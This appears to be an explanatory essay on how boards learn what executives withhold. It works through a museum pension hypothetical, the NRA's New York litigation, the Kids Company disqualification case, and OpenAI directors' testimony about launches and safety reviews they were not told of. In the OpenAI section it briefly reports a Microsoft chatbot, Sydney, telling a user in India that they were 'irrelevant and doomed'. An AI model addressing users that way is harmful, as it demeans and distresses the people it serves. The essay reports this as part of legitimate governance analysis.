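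Suppose a museum's chief executive has a contract promising a retirement payment of three times her final salary, and the board is considering a raise from $300,000 to $400,000. The contract is in the files, and two of the nine directors were on the board when it was signed. If the meeting papers cover only the raise, most of the directors will think they are voting on $100,000 a year, when they are also adding $300,000 to the retirement payment. The chief executive could tell them this in one sentence, and she would find it hard to explain why she didn't.

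### When the board does not ask

An executive who withholds information is not excused merely because the board failed to ask for it. In *Mills Acquisition Co. v. Macmillan* (1989), a publisher's chief executive had tipped off his preferred bidder during an auction for the company and did not tell the board. The Delaware Supreme Court called his silence a fraud on the board. It also criticised the directors, whose poor supervision of the auction had given him the opportunity.

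The directors' behaviour can still help the executive in other ways. If they discussed limiting the pension without asking what it was worth, they may have known already. An executive might also reasonably believe that they knew, which is partly why Grasso was entitled to a trial. If a board has clearly said it does not want a certain kind of detail, the executive has a good reason to leave it out, at least on matters in which the executive has no personal stake.

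After *Haley*, the law firm Pillsbury advised directors to ask negotiators about conflicts of interest rather than rely on them to volunteer the information. The same advice applies to pay. A director who asks for the total cost of a pay package, including the pension, may get a figure that changes the vote. If the figure is false, the director will have much better evidence than Spitzer had, because it is easier to prove that an executive gave a false figure than that an omission misled the board.

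## The National Rifle Association: blocked reports and approval after the fact

In 2020, New York's attorney general used the same nonprofit law against the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights group. Unlike the case against Grasso, this one went to trial, and the jury had to judge the organisation as well as its executives.

The NRA is a New York nonprofit whose roughly five million members elect its 76-seat board. Wayne LaPierre joined as a lobbyist in 1977 and became chief executive in 1991, according to the news outlet The Trace. He held the post, under the title of executive vice president, until January 2024.

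A board of 76 people cannot question a chief executive closely, so much of the checking fell to an audit committee, which had five members in 2018 and was responsible for overseeing financial controls and reviewing insiders' deals with the NRA. According to The Conversation's summary of the complaint, the state alleged that the committee did neither and brushed off whistleblowers. In a later version of the complaint, the New York Attorney General (2021) also alleged that the board had set LaPierre's pay without considering his full compensation, much as the stock exchange's directors may have done with Grasso's.

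### The accountants' list

In 2018 the NRA's accountants wrote a two-page *List of Top Concerns for the Audit Committee*. Among other things, they reported:

- payments to the "significant other" of the treasurer, Wilson Phillips;
- undisclosed pay for some directors, arranged "behind the scenes" with the NRA's suppliers;
- a forced payment of $70,000 to a company that, they wrote, did not exist;
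- a $1.8 million bill from a television company for renting a house that belonged to one of its owners;
- more than $1 million worth of guns that nobody could locate;
- managers misleading the board about the costs of Carry Guard, an NRA insurance programme.

NRA Watch's *NRA Accountants' List of Top Concerns Memo* (2021), from a site critical of the association, links the $70,000 to a plan to buy a mansion for LaPierre. According to The Trace (2019), Emily Cummins, who managed tax and risk, had already compiled a handwritten memo on financial mismanagement dated July 12. NRA Watch's *July 2018 Personal Statement* (2021) recounts that the director of accounting operations also gave the committee a statement that month, saying that earlier concerns had been "dismissed" or "explained away".

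These were red flags in the *Caremark* sense, and the staff took them to the right committee. The rest of the board heard much less. The committee met on July 30, 2018, and its report for the September board meeting lists routine business "not rising to the level of Board action". It records that Cummins gave an update on risk management and that the committee met privately with "counsel and staff", but the unredacted text does not mention the complaints.

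According to the same report, Phillips and Joshua Powell, the executive director of general operations, attended the July meeting, although the accountants had named both of them in the list. It is not clear whether they left before the private session, which matters because it is much harder to complain to a committee when the subjects of the complaint are in the room.

### A director asks to see the bills

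In September 2018, Oliver North, a retired Marine officer and longtime director, became the NRA's president, a post separate from LaPierre's. In March 2019, he and the two vice presidents asked the audit committee for an independent review of bills from the NRA's outside law firm, Brewer, Attorneys & Counselors. North said the bills totaled more than $19 million.

*Defense of LtCol Oliver North to the NRA's Baseless and Illegal Attempt* (North, 2020) includes North's letter to LaPierre about what followed. By North's account, the NRA's general counsel, John Frazer, first offered him most of the invoices, then said LaPierre had changed his mind and North could see only monthly totals. The same day, LaPierre sent North a letter telling him to "cease and desist". North's presidency ended in April, and the NRA later tried to expel him.

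LaPierre's objection was that North was also an employee of Ackerman McQueen, the NRA's public relations firm, and the Brewer firm was examining Ackerman's dealings with the NRA. The conflict was real, and North had asked for a say in choosing the reviewer. But the audit committee could have chosen one without him. His conflict was a weak reason to keep a director from seeing bills of that size, and it did not justify leaving them unreviewed.

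Section 715-b of the Not-for-Profit Corporation Law requires nonprofits above a certain size to have a whistleblower policy that protects directors, officers, employees and volunteers who in good faith report illegal conduct, fraud or breaches of the organisation's own policies. North's lawyers argued that the NRA's policy improperly protected only employees. Such a limit would leave directors unprotected if they faced retaliation for asking unwelcome questions.

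The board adopted a broader policy on January 5, 2024, three days before the trial, at the meeting where LaPierre announced his resignation. According to the NRA's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2024), it works roughly as follows:

1. Anyone can report a concern through several channels, including an outside company's anonymous hotline.
2. A compliance officer who answers to the audit committee, not to the chief executive, decides whether to investigate.
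3. The officer reports to the committee at every meeting and tells its chair promptly about urgent matters, such as retaliation or accounting problems.
4. People who are the subject of a complaint must stay out of the discussion and the vote.

The fourth rule deals with having the accused in the room. But the policy does not require the committee to tell the full board what it hears, so the other directors still depend on the committee to pass on bad news.

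### When New York lets a board approve a deal late

A related-party transaction is a deal involving the organisation in which an insider, such as a director, an officer or a close relative of either, has a financial interest. Section 715 of the same law forbids such a deal unless the board or an authorised committee determines that it is fair, reasonable and in the organisation's best interest. The insider must disclose the material facts about that interest. If the interest is substantial, a charity's board must also consider alternatives before entering the deal, approve it by a majority of those present, and record its reasons at the time.

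A board that skipped these steps can sometimes repair the omission by ratification, which means approving the deal afterwards. When the attorney general sues, ratification is a defence only if the deal was fair, reasonable and in the organisation's best interest when the organisation entered it. In addition, before the attorney general asks for information about the deal, the board or committee must have:

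- found in good faith that the deal met that standard, after considering any available alternatives if the insider's interest was substantial;
- recorded what had gone wrong and why it was ratifying the deal;
- adopted procedures to follow the rules in future.

The deadline benefits boards that find their own mistakes. But only an actual request for information triggers it, even if someone expects one earlier. According to JD Supra, LaPierre and at least one other director learned in mid-2017 that the attorney general's office was interested in the NRA. That knowledge alone would not have prevented the audit committee from ratifying deals in 2018.

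One of them was North's contract with Ackerman McQueen, dated May 15, 2018. The committee approved it nearly four months later, on September 6. In its resolution, the committee cited North's leadership, fundraising record and television experience, and the lack of other candidates. It found the arrangement "fair, reasonable, and in the best interest of the NRA", told North to abstain from votes about Ackerman, and required advance approval of any material change.

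The resolution closely follows the statute's wording on fairness, but it omits North's pay and any mention that someone should have sought approval sooner. Considering alternatives is also less useful once the contract is in force. In May the committee could have asked whether the NRA wanted this arrangement at all. By September, refusing approval would have meant disrupting a job North had already left Fox News to take.

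### A secret bankruptcy

In January 2021 the NRA's board approved a new employment contract that gave LaPierre power to reorganise or restructure the association's affairs. Later that month he relied on the contract as authority to put the NRA into bankruptcy in Texas. He had not told most of the directors that he was planning a bankruptcy, and even a director who read the whole contract carefully could have remained unaware of the plan.

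Judge Harlin Hale dismissed the NRA's bankruptcy case, *In re National Rifle Association of America* (2021), after 12 days of testimony. He found that the NRA had filed in bad faith, to gain an unfair advantage in the New York lawsuit and to escape the state's regulation. LaPierre testified that the NRA would not have needed to file without that lawsuit.

Hale was most concerned by the "surreptitious manner" in which LaPierre had obtained and used the authority to file for bankruptcy, according to NRA Watch's *Court Dismisses NRA Bankruptcy Case* (2021). He called it "nothing less than shocking" that LaPierre had excluded so many people, including most of the board, the chief financial officer and the general counsel. Hale also wrote that the NRA's governance and internal controls had been inadequate, and that some of the conduct that worried him was continuing.

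The secrecy was not the legal ground for dismissal, so Hale did not decide whether LaPierre had breached his duty of candour to the board. But King & Spalding's *Not in My Court* notes that Hale promised to revisit his concerns about disclosure and secrecy if the NRA filed again, and warned that they could lead him to appoint a trustee to take over.

Craig Spray, whom the NRA had hired in 2018 to improve its finances, criticised the bankruptcy to LaPierre shortly after the filing. The state's lawyer told the jury that LaPierre dismissed him two days later. Two months earlier, Spray had declined to sign the NRA's annual tax return because he was unsure where some of the figures came from.

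### What the jury found

The jury returned its verdict in February 2024. Its findings had to have the support of five of the six jurors, who applied the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not". The New York Supreme Court's *Verdict Sheet* (2024), from the state's main trial court, contains the questions and the sums. Firearms Coalition's *New York Court's Findings of Fault Within NRA*, an opinion article supporting the NRA's reformers, goes through the jury's answers:

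- **Charitable assets.** The NRA failed to administer itself and its assets properly at some time between March 2014 and May 2022.
- **Whistleblower policy.** It lacked a lawful policy at some time between March 2017 and January 2020.
- **Whistleblowers.** It failed all eight people named on the sheet, by not evaluating complaints or by permitting retaliation. The question combined the two.
- **LaPierre.** He breached his duties and cost the NRA $5.4 million, of which he had repaid $1,048,769.98. There was cause to remove him.
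- **Phillips.** He breached his duties and cost the NRA $2 million.

Frazer also breached his duties, but the jury ordered no payment from him and found no cause to remove him. Seven of the eight whistleblowers, including North, had been directors, and the eighth was Spray. The verdict sheet had no question about Cummins or the other accountants who had complained in 2018.

The jury also considered twelve related-party deals, two in questions of their own and ten in a list:

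| Deal | Did the board or a committee properly approve or ratify it? |
|---|---|
| LaPierre's 2018 post-employment contract | Yes |
| Phillips's post-employment consulting contract | No |
| Hair and makeup for LaPierre's wife, Susan | No |
| Speaking fees for David Keene, a director | No |
| Speaking fees for Sandra Froman, a director | Yes |
| Appearances and shooting instruction by Dave Butz, a director | Yes |
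| North's contract with Ackerman McQueen | Yes |
| Three sets of payments involving Marion Hammer, a director | Yes, all three |
| Payments to a consultancy, in which Powell's wife had an interest | Yes |
| Payments to Powell's father for photography | Yes |

That makes nine of twelve. Brewer, Attorneys & Counselors put the count at eight of ten in a statement, which is right for the list but leaves out the separate contracts. The version in Shooting Sports USA's *NRA Responds To New York Trial Verdict* has fourteen of sixteen, which matches nothing on the sheet. None of the ten listed deals had proper approval in advance, according to *NRA Loses Corruption Case, LaPierre Liable for Millions*, so all eight approvals on that list came afterwards.

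Phillips's contract paid him $30,000 a month for consulting that, the state said, he never did. The jury awarded nothing over the contract, but it held him liable for $2 million on a separate finding that he had neglected his duties as treasurer.

Ratification was therefore a good defence for most of the deals, but it did not prevent the broader finding against the NRA about its assets. A committee can make a fair contract lawful by approving it late, but an organisation that repeatedly discovers its insiders' contracts after signing them has a supervision problem. Five of the people with an interest in the listed deals were directors, which gives some support to the accountants' complaint that such payments impaired the board's independence.

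### Victim or participant?

The NRA argued that insiders and suppliers had deceived it. "Misconduct against the NRA is not misconduct by the NRA," its lawyer Sarah Rogers told the jury. There was evidence of concealment. LaPierre and other executives charged private jets, hotels and meals to Ackerman McQueen's credit cards, and Ackerman recovered the money from the NRA through vague invoices. Only a small group inside the NRA knew about this arrangement, which an accountant hired by the state estimated cost $4.3 million from 2015 to 2019.

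The NRA also said it had corrected itself. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), Charles Cotton, who chaired the audit committee in 2018 and was NRA president by the verdict, said the board had acted immediately on any violations from that summer. Some of the accountants who had complained still worked at the NRA and testified that compliance had become a "way of life".

The state replied that key directors had "helped and covered for LaPierre" and that abuses had continued. From 2012 to 2021 the NRA paid one supplier $45 million more than its contracts authorised, about a third of that after 2018. LaPierre approved the overpayments, and he and his family had taken trips on the supplier's yacht. He did not report the trips on his internal disclosure forms until the day he was due to testify in the bankruptcy.

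The verdict does not fully settle this dispute, because the jury could have accepted that the NRA reformed in 2018 and still found that it had mismanaged its assets before then. The whistleblower findings are harder to reconcile with the NRA's account, because North asked for the legal bills in 2019 and Spray lost his job in 2021. The concealment defence is fairly persuasive for directors who saw only disguised invoices before 2018, but much less so for the committee members who received the accountants' list. None of them was a defendant, so the jury did not decide whether any had personally breached a duty.

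### New people on the audit committee

The trial judge, Joel Cohen, decided the non-monetary remedies himself. In July 2024 he refused to appoint an outside monitor, which he considered "a last resort, not the first", but he criticised the NRA's "lack of accountability" since the verdict, according to NTD's *Judge Denies New York AG's Request for NRA Monitor*.

Cohen's final judgment that December bars anyone who served on the audit committee between 2014 and 2022 from serving on it again, which meant replacing at least two current members, according to ABA Journal's *NRA must hire court-approved compliance consultant*. Bearing Arms (2024) reported that the full board must elect the committee. The Trace (2024) adds that the NRA must seek board candidates with little or no service before 2022, study whether its board is the right size, and tell members each year what its leaders spend on first-class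 travel. In the Sibley Hospital case, Judge Gesell had left the trustees in place and improved the information they received. Cohen took some of the same approach, but he also concluded that the audit committee needed different members.

LaPierre appealed on points of law without disputing the jury's findings. He argued that a law requiring officers to "account for" their conduct obliged him only to explain it. In June 2026, the New York Appellate Division, First Department, unanimously rejected his appeal, holding in *People of the State of New York v. National Rifle Association* (2026) that the law can also require repayment. The provision applies to directors as well as officers and covers losses caused by neglect.

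The court also upheld a ten-year ban on LaPierre serving as an NRA officer or director, and a requirement that he and the NRA get a judge's approval before settling what he owes. Boards can usually decide for themselves whether to accept less than the organization is owed, but the court cited LaPierre's decades of control over the NRA's board.

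## Kids Company: a court that sided with the trustees

In 1996 Camila Batmanghelidjh, a psychotherapist, opened a drop-in centre for children under railway arches in south London. It grew into Kids Company, a charity that offered meals, therapy, schooling and sometimes cash to vulnerable young people in London, Bristol and Liverpool. Children could refer themselves. Batmanghelidjh was its chief executive, its public face and an exceptional fundraiser. Central government alone gave the charity at least £42 million before it collapsed in August 2015.

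The Official Receiver, the public official who investigates failed companies in England, asked the High Court to ban Batmanghelidjh and the charity's trustees from running companies. English charities call their board members trustees, and because this charity was incorporated, its trustees were also company directors. Serle Court's *Re Keeping Kids Company; Official Receiver v Atkinson*, a note from the chambers of one of the Official Receiver's barristers, describes the case as probably the first of its kind against charity trustees. One trustee accepted a ban before trial. The other seven and Batmanghelidjh fought the case for ten weeks in late 2020. Mrs Justice Falk rejected the case against all eight in *Re Keeping Kids Company* (2021).

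### An "unsustainable business model"

The Official Receiver alleged that the defendants had caused or allowed the charity to run an "unsustainable business model" from September 27, 2013, the day the board approved the previous year's accounts, and that by November 30, 2014 they knew, or should have known, that it would inevitably fail without immediate change. He did not accuse anyone of dishonesty or personal gain. He wanted a six-year ban for Batmanghelidjh and bans of two and a half to four years for the trustees.

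The charity was short of cash. It spent most of its money on staff, steadily through the year, but most donations arrived towards the end. It had low reserves, so it borrowed from supporters and paid many bills late. By the end of October 2014 it owed £2.2 million in loans, and some of its self-employed workers were still waiting for money they had earned in July. Private donors had to pay for the charity's growth because its government grants were largely flat from 2012 to 2014, according to the press summary of the High Court's judgment in *Re Keeping Kids Company* (2021).

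Part of the allegation was that the trustees had failed to control Batmanghelidjh, who dominated the charity and resisted any change to how it worked.

### "Camila telling us all the answers"

Some of the best evidence that the chief executive, Camila Batmanghelidjh, dominated the board came from the trustees. In late 2013 they filled in a survey on how well the board was working. Vincent O'Brien, an accountant who chaired the finance committee, wrote "CEO is too dominant?" and "We talk a lot but don't seem to impose our views". He also complained that board meetings "tend to be Camila telling us all the answers", and that the trustees approved hardly any major decisions in advance. The vice chair, Richard Handover, reported in his March 2014 summary of the replies that the chief executive made most of the decisions, which were "often predetermined", and that the charity's finances would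 always be a "white knuckle ride".

The comments seemed to support the case against the trustees, and Falk accepted that they were significant. But she thought they showed a board that had chosen to give an effective chief executive wide authority, not one that was unable to control her. O'Brien had been asked where the board could improve, and had phrased the remark about dominance as a question.

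The rest of the record supported her reading. The board met about six times a year. The finance committee met at least nine times a year, and monthly by 2014. Trustees received detailed financial reports at every board meeting. They questioned Batmanghelidjh and her staff about budgets, tax debts, late payments and spending on the charity's most expensive clients. Other managers attended meetings and took instructions there, so Batmanghelidjh was not the board's only source of information.

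### The winter of 2014

The questioning became much tougher that November. On November 10 the finance director, Diane Hamilton, told the finance committee that the charity's assets did not cover its liabilities, which "indicates insolvency", although it could keep trading if the expected income arrived. On November 21 O'Brien asked for a stronger contingency plan and a budget that justified every expense from scratch. Five days later Batmanghelidjh told the board that she expected to end the year £2,000 in credit, and O'Brien said he doubted it.

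The income projections that went to the finance committee on November 21 apparently included £1 million from a potential donor, David Kendrick. He declined the next day, but Batmanghelidjh did not mention this at the board meeting on November 26. O'Brien learned of it a day or two later, when Hamilton called to say that three expected sources of money had not come through.

O'Brien emailed the other trustees on November 28 and proposed immediate controls on spending. Batmanghelidjh replied that "we can't be micromanaged long-distance". On December 1 she gave senior staff the impression that they should not speak to trustees without her consent. A week later she asked the trustees to bring concerns directly to her, and assured them that she had "always been very transparent".

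The trustees arranged to meet without her on December 10, though she found out and came for part of the meeting. On December 15 they agreed with her that a trustee would have to sign off all new leases, loans and contracts, and that staff numbers would stay within budget. She accepted these controls reluctantly, and wrote in January that she would not be a "puppet Chief Executive".

The trustees' treatment of Hamilton is harder to defend. When she emailed O'Brien again on December 15, he told her to raise her points at the finance committee, because the trustees wanted communication to be open. Handover probably told her to go through "proper channels", which meant starting with Batmanghelidjh. Hamilton took both replies as instructions to stop contacting trustees. Falk accepted that neither man meant that, and Hamilton attended the committee's meeting three days later, where the trustees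 discussed her points and Batmanghelidjh was absent for most of it. But it is risky for a board to send a worried finance director back to the person she is worried about. Hamilton and three other senior managers had left, or were leaving, by early February.

### Why the case failed

By March 2015 the trustees wanted to cut £6.6 million from annual spending of roughly £24 million. Batmanghelidjh offered a 10% cut, which O'Brien told her was not enough. Another trustee complained in an email that "we seem to be going round in circles". O'Brien resigned at the end of the month. The Official Receiver's best argument was that the board should have forced through deep cuts months earlier.

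Falk agreed that the charity had taken on spending before it had secured the income to pay for it. But she thought the trustees had reasonable grounds for waiting:

- Auditors had approved the 2012 and 2013 accounts without reservation, and Hamilton had confirmed in September 2014 that the charity could continue as a going concern.
- Ministers had encouraged the trustees to expect more money and had indicated that they did not want any centres to close.
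- Deep cuts meant closing centres, which would have cut off vulnerable children. The trustees needed to know what the government would fund before choosing which ones.

The trustees had also considered replacing Batmanghelidjh. At the December 10 meeting they agreed that she could not remain chief executive permanently, but that the charity would lose too many donors if she left at once. Falk considered this a realistic judgment about someone with strong views whom the charity could not risk alienating.

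In July 2015 the government agreed to a £3 million rescue grant, which a hedge fund manager, Stuart Roden, would match with private money. Batmanghelidjh agreed to step down as chief executive. The grant arrived on July 30, the day allegations of sexual assault at the charity became public. Donations became almost impossible to raise, and the charity closed. In January 2016 the police dropped their investigation and reported finding no failings in how the charity protected children. Falk concluded that the rescue would probably have worked without the allegations, which made it very difficult to argue that the charity had been bound to fail.

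Batmanghelidjh was a paid employee and had never been a director, so the Official Receiver had to prove that she had acted as one in practice. Falk found that she had not, because both she and the trustees understood that the board had the final say. The finding also helped the trustees, since a board that makes the final decisions has not surrendered control. Falk added that even if Batmanghelidjh had acted as a director, she would not have banned her. She did criticise Batmanghelidjh for being too optimistic about income and very slow to accept how serious the position was. But Batmanghelidjh had not tried to hide the cash shortages from the trustees when they occurred.

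### Delegation, volunteers and hindsight

English law lets directors delegate the running of a charity to a chief executive, and trust that person's competence and integrity "to a reasonable extent". They must still supervise. Falk wrote that "Proper delegation does not involve abdication", which is close to what Judge Gesell told Sibley Hospital's trustees in 1974. Her account of what this requires is more practical than most. Directors must:

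- learn enough about the organisation to do their job, and keep that knowledge up to date;
- make sure that someone identifies and manages the main risks, including financial ones;
- have a way to ensure that staff carry out the board's decisions, and follow up on important ones;
- act if they have reason to doubt a manager's competence, honesty, information or willingness to follow instructions, for example by replacing the manager or hiring more staff.

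Trustees may rely on what managers tell them unless they have cause for concern, so how closely they must watch a chief executive depends on how much reason they have to worry. This duty does not rule out a chief executive with a dominant personality. Several trustees testified that good chief executives are often difficult people who push back, and the judge, Mrs Justice Falk, seems to have agreed. In her view, the most important sign of trouble is a chief executive who will not carry out the board's decisions.

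The Official Receiver had treated the failure as collective, but Falk said a court must assess each director separately, based on what that director did. Erica Bolton, for example, worked in public relations and sat on neither the finance nor the governance committee, so she could reasonably rely on colleagues with more financial experience.

The Official Receiver argued that the charity's status was irrelevant because company law applies to every company. Falk agreed that charity trustees have the same duties as other directors and face the same test for a ban. But she said a judge has to apply that test to the facts, and an unpaid volunteer who oversees a paid management team cannot reasonably be expected to do as much as a full-time executive. She also quoted judges going back to 1826 who had declined to punish charity trustees for honest mistakes, because harshness would put sensible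 people off serving. In 1998, one of them extended this to "honest, even stupid mistakes".

She observed that it was "attractively easy" to criticise the trustees with hindsight for not cutting sooner. A court has to ask what courses were open to a reasonable director given the information available at the time. If there were several, a director who chose the wrong one has made an error of judgment, which is not enough for a ban.

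Official guidance can mislead trustees about whether they must guarantee a charity's solvency. In March 2015 Jane Tyler, a lawyer and trustee, reminded her colleagues that they had to ensure the charity "is and will remain solvent". She was following *The Essential Trustee*, a guide from the Charity Commission, the charity regulator for England and Wales. The July 2015 version dropped the reference to solvency. Falk thought this was presumably because the law does not require trustees to guarantee it.

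### The regulator's harsher view

The Charity Commission had opened its own inquiry on August 20, 2015, but waited for the court case to finish and published its report only on February 10, 2022, according to Withers' *England & Wales Charity Commission releases result of inquiry into Kids Company* (2022). The Commission agreed with the court that there had been no dishonesty, bad faith or improper gain, Robinson explains in *Charity Commission report on Kids Company* (2022). But it made a formal finding of "mismanagement in the administration of the charity", mainly because Kids Company had repeatedly paid its workers, the tax authority and other creditors late.

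The report also criticised the trustees for not acting sooner on the risks of the charity's model, which they had known about, according to Saffery's *Charity Commission's Kids Company report contains important lessons for the sector* (2022). There were also gaps in the records of decisions about spending on individual children. Some of these records were destroyed as the charity collapsed, and others may never have existed. The Charity Commission's *Official report criticises former trustees of Kids Company* acknowledges that the trustees tried to stop the destruction when they learned of it.

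Maurice Turnor Gardner's *Kids Company* (2022) argues that these conclusions differ significantly from the court's. The firm had represented O'Brien at the trial, so it was not neutral, but the difference in tone is plain. Falk called the trustees "highly impressive and dedicated" and said the public needed no protection from them.

Falk and the Charity Commission differed little on the facts, though. Falk also found that the charity had paid people late and taken "significant advantage" of many creditors' goodwill. But to ban directors for incompetence, a court must find incompetence "of a high degree", so extreme that their decisions fell outside the range open to reasonable people. The Commission only had to decide whether the trustees had administered the charity badly. A charity that keeps paying its workers months late is badly administered, even if each decision that led to the delay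 was defensible. Falk and the Commission came closer to disagreeing about whether the trustees should have made cuts sooner, but Falk distinguished between whether an earlier restructuring would have been reasonable and whether only an incompetent board would have failed to attempt one.

Michael Kerman, the charity's former clinical director, challenged the report in court. Sheldon (2025) ruled on the case, *R (Kerman) v The Charity Commission*, on May 20, 2025. According to the Charity Commission's statement the next day, he upheld the finding of mismanagement as based on "ample evidence" and rejected a claim that the Commission had decided the outcome in advance. The Commission was the defendant, so the statement is one side's account, and it did not win on every point. Its amended report, *Charity Inquiry*, notes that three paragraphs were changed and a fourth removed because of the judgment.

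### What the emails were worth

The judgment would not bind an American court, and the case was not about damages. An earlier ruling had excluded from the trial the question of whether the trustees had breached their duty of care. Still, Falk took her test of reasonable decisions from English cases on that duty, so the trustees would probably have had a good defence to a claim of carelessness. Under *Caremark*, which requires bad faith, a plaintiff would have had almost no chance of winning.

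In the United States, directors of the Lemington nursing home had to pay damages for leaving failing managers in charge. The Kids Company trustees also received serious warnings, but they responded to Hamilton's call within a day or so, imposed controls within three weeks and kept demanding cuts. They could prove this because they had argued in writing. O'Brien's emails and private notes were especially useful because they showed that he doubted the forecasts at the time.

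The formal minutes were much less useful. They were brief, one of Batmanghelidjh's assistants generally wrote them, and the trustees usually saw drafts only with the papers for the next meeting. One draft recorded that the board was "comfortable with" the charity's finances in November 2014. The final version changed this to "aware of" and added that the trustees thought the situation neither desirable nor sustainable. There were no minutes of the two crucial meetings that December.

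The trustees could have lost the case because of these gaps. In January 2015 Handover and another trustee met two unhappy managers in a hotel and took no notes. One of the managers later typed up his account, in which Handover said he had seen the finances and "there wasn't a problem". Falk acknowledged that a written record like this would normally carry particular weight. She preferred the trustees' account partly because she had heard them testify at length, and partly because the manager had sent an admiring resignation email a week after the meeting.

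Directors in Delaware may not get that opportunity, because a case like *Marchand* can depend on the minutes before anyone testifies. At that stage, a board that questioned its chief executive closely but didn't record the questions could look much like one that never asked any.

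## OpenAI: product launches the board learned of afterwards

The trustees of Kids Company could defend themselves with emails and notes from the time. Much more of the public evidence about OpenAI is testimony that former directors and executives gave years later, in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk's claims were for breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the jury did not have to decide whether Altman owed the directors notice of a launch.

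In 2022 and 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company, which built and sold the AI models. Altman ran the company and sat on the nonprofit's board. Entrepreneur India's *We Learnt About ChatGPT Launch on X* lists the six directors who made up the board by November 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were executives, and the other three were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. A year earlier the board was larger and included Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk's, and Reid Hoffman, an early investor. When former directors say that "the board" did not know about a launch, they presumably mean the members who did not work at OpenAI.

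### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Altman announced, "today we launched ChatGPT," and invited people to try it (Willison, 2026).

Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She repeated the main point under oath in a deposition, and the jury watched a video of it on May 6, 2026. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports her testimony that she found out by seeing screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, saying, "I was used to the board not being very informed about things."

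A Business Insider report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, gives a different account of the same deposition. In this version, Toner first learned of the release when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. Both accounts could be true, since the question might have sent her to Twitter, and the news did not come from Altman in either one. The second is more interesting for a lawyer because it means at least one employee suspected the board had not been told.

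Zilis testified in person that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication", and that this was the first concern about Altman she had raised internally. She was not a neutral witness. Musk's lawyers represented her, and one of OpenAI's lawyers mocked her for remembering messages that she had not recalled in her deposition. But McCauley also confirmed the episode in a 2025 deposition, which *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes in part. She agreed that Altman's failure to inform the board before ChatGPT's release was one of the incidents behind his dismissal. This is the best supported of the episodes because three directors gave sworn evidence about it.

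Hardly anyone at OpenAI seems to have expected much from ChatGPT. Willison (2023) quotes a press report, based partly on an employee's account, in which many staff who were not directly involved, including some who worked on safety, did not realise it had launched. Others ran a betting pool on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. The phrase "low-key research preview" became a joke inside OpenAI, and employees put it on laptop stickers.

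The directors also knew a good deal about the technology. Toner testified that the board saw a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out with a weaker model. On October 1, 2022, Altman emailed the board about a language model that was roughly as capable as the older GPT-3 and that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to release it "soon", before a competitor released something similar, and said the board would discuss the strategy further at its next meeting. The email became an exhibit at the trial and is awkward for both sides. It shows that Altman did tell the directors about some releases in advance, which makes his silence about ChatGPT look less like a policy of secrecy, but also that he thought the planned release of a fairly modest model was worth an email to the board.

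### Three claims about safety reviews

The Deployment Safety Board, an internal body separate from the board of directors, reviewed models before release. The two are easy to confuse in news reports that mention "the safety board" and "the board" in the same paragraph. In her deposition, Toner said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

McCauley's deposition covers three separate allegations about this body, and she confirmed each by answering yes to a lawyer's question:

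| Subject | What Altman allegedly did | Who lacked accurate information |
|---|---|---|
| A test of GPT-4 in India | Did not disclose that it had gone ahead without the safety board's review | The directors |
| Three enhancements to GPT-4 | Said that the safety board had approved all three | Probably the directors |
| GPT-4 Turbo, a later model | Said that the legal department had told him it needed no review | Mira Murati, the chief technology officer |

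The test in India apparently ran through Bing, the search engine of Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. McCauley's short answer does not give a date. In February 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that a user in India had complained on Microsoft's support forum on November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT's launch, about a chatbot called Sydney that had written "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft acknowledged that Sydney was a precursor of its new Bing chatbot.

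That is decent evidence of a test in India in late 2022, but it does not identify the model. In March 2023 Microsoft confirmed that its new Bing preview had been running on an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks, which goes back only to early February (Fortune, 2023). Among these accounts, only McCauley's testimony identifies the model tested in India as GPT-4. She may well be right, since GPT-4 was working well enough to demonstrate in the summer of 2022. But Microsoft's statement does not prove it, and neither does evidence about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced about a year after the forum complaint.

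It is also unclear when Altman learned that the test had skipped the review. McCauley agreed that Altman had failed to disclose it, which implies that he knew. If Microsoft ran the test without telling him, the complaint against him is weaker, at least for the period before he found out.

The lawyer's question did not specify who had heard Altman say that the safety board had approved the three enhancements. In her 2024 interview, Toner alleged more broadly that on several occasions he gave the directors "inaccurate information about the formal safety processes". According to Fortune (2024), she said this made it basically impossible for the board to know how well those processes worked. If the enhancements were one of those occasions, the claim about them is the most serious of the three allegations, because it would mean Altman made a false statement to the directors about a safety control.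 It also has the least public detail. OpenAI replied in 2024 that it was "disappointed" Toner kept revisiting these issues, and pointed to an outside review of the dismissal.

**GPT-4 Turbo.** Murati is the best witness here because she dealt with the matter herself. She testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). When a lawyer asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel, and found that his version and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review.

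Coverage of her testimony does not name the model, but her account matches McCauley's closely enough that the model is almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo. McCauley added that "we saw screenshots to that effect". On this evidence, Altman made the alleged false statement to an executive rather than to the board, and the directors learned of it afterwards from documents.

Press reports also differ on whether a review took place. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyer contended Altman released the model without one, and Musk's expert on nonprofit governance gave an opinion based on that assumption. Murati's account contradicts it. She now runs a competitor of OpenAI, but she had no obvious reason to invent a detail that makes the episode less damaging. She also testified that her complaint was about "Sam creating chaos," not safety, and she had wanted him back after the dismissal.

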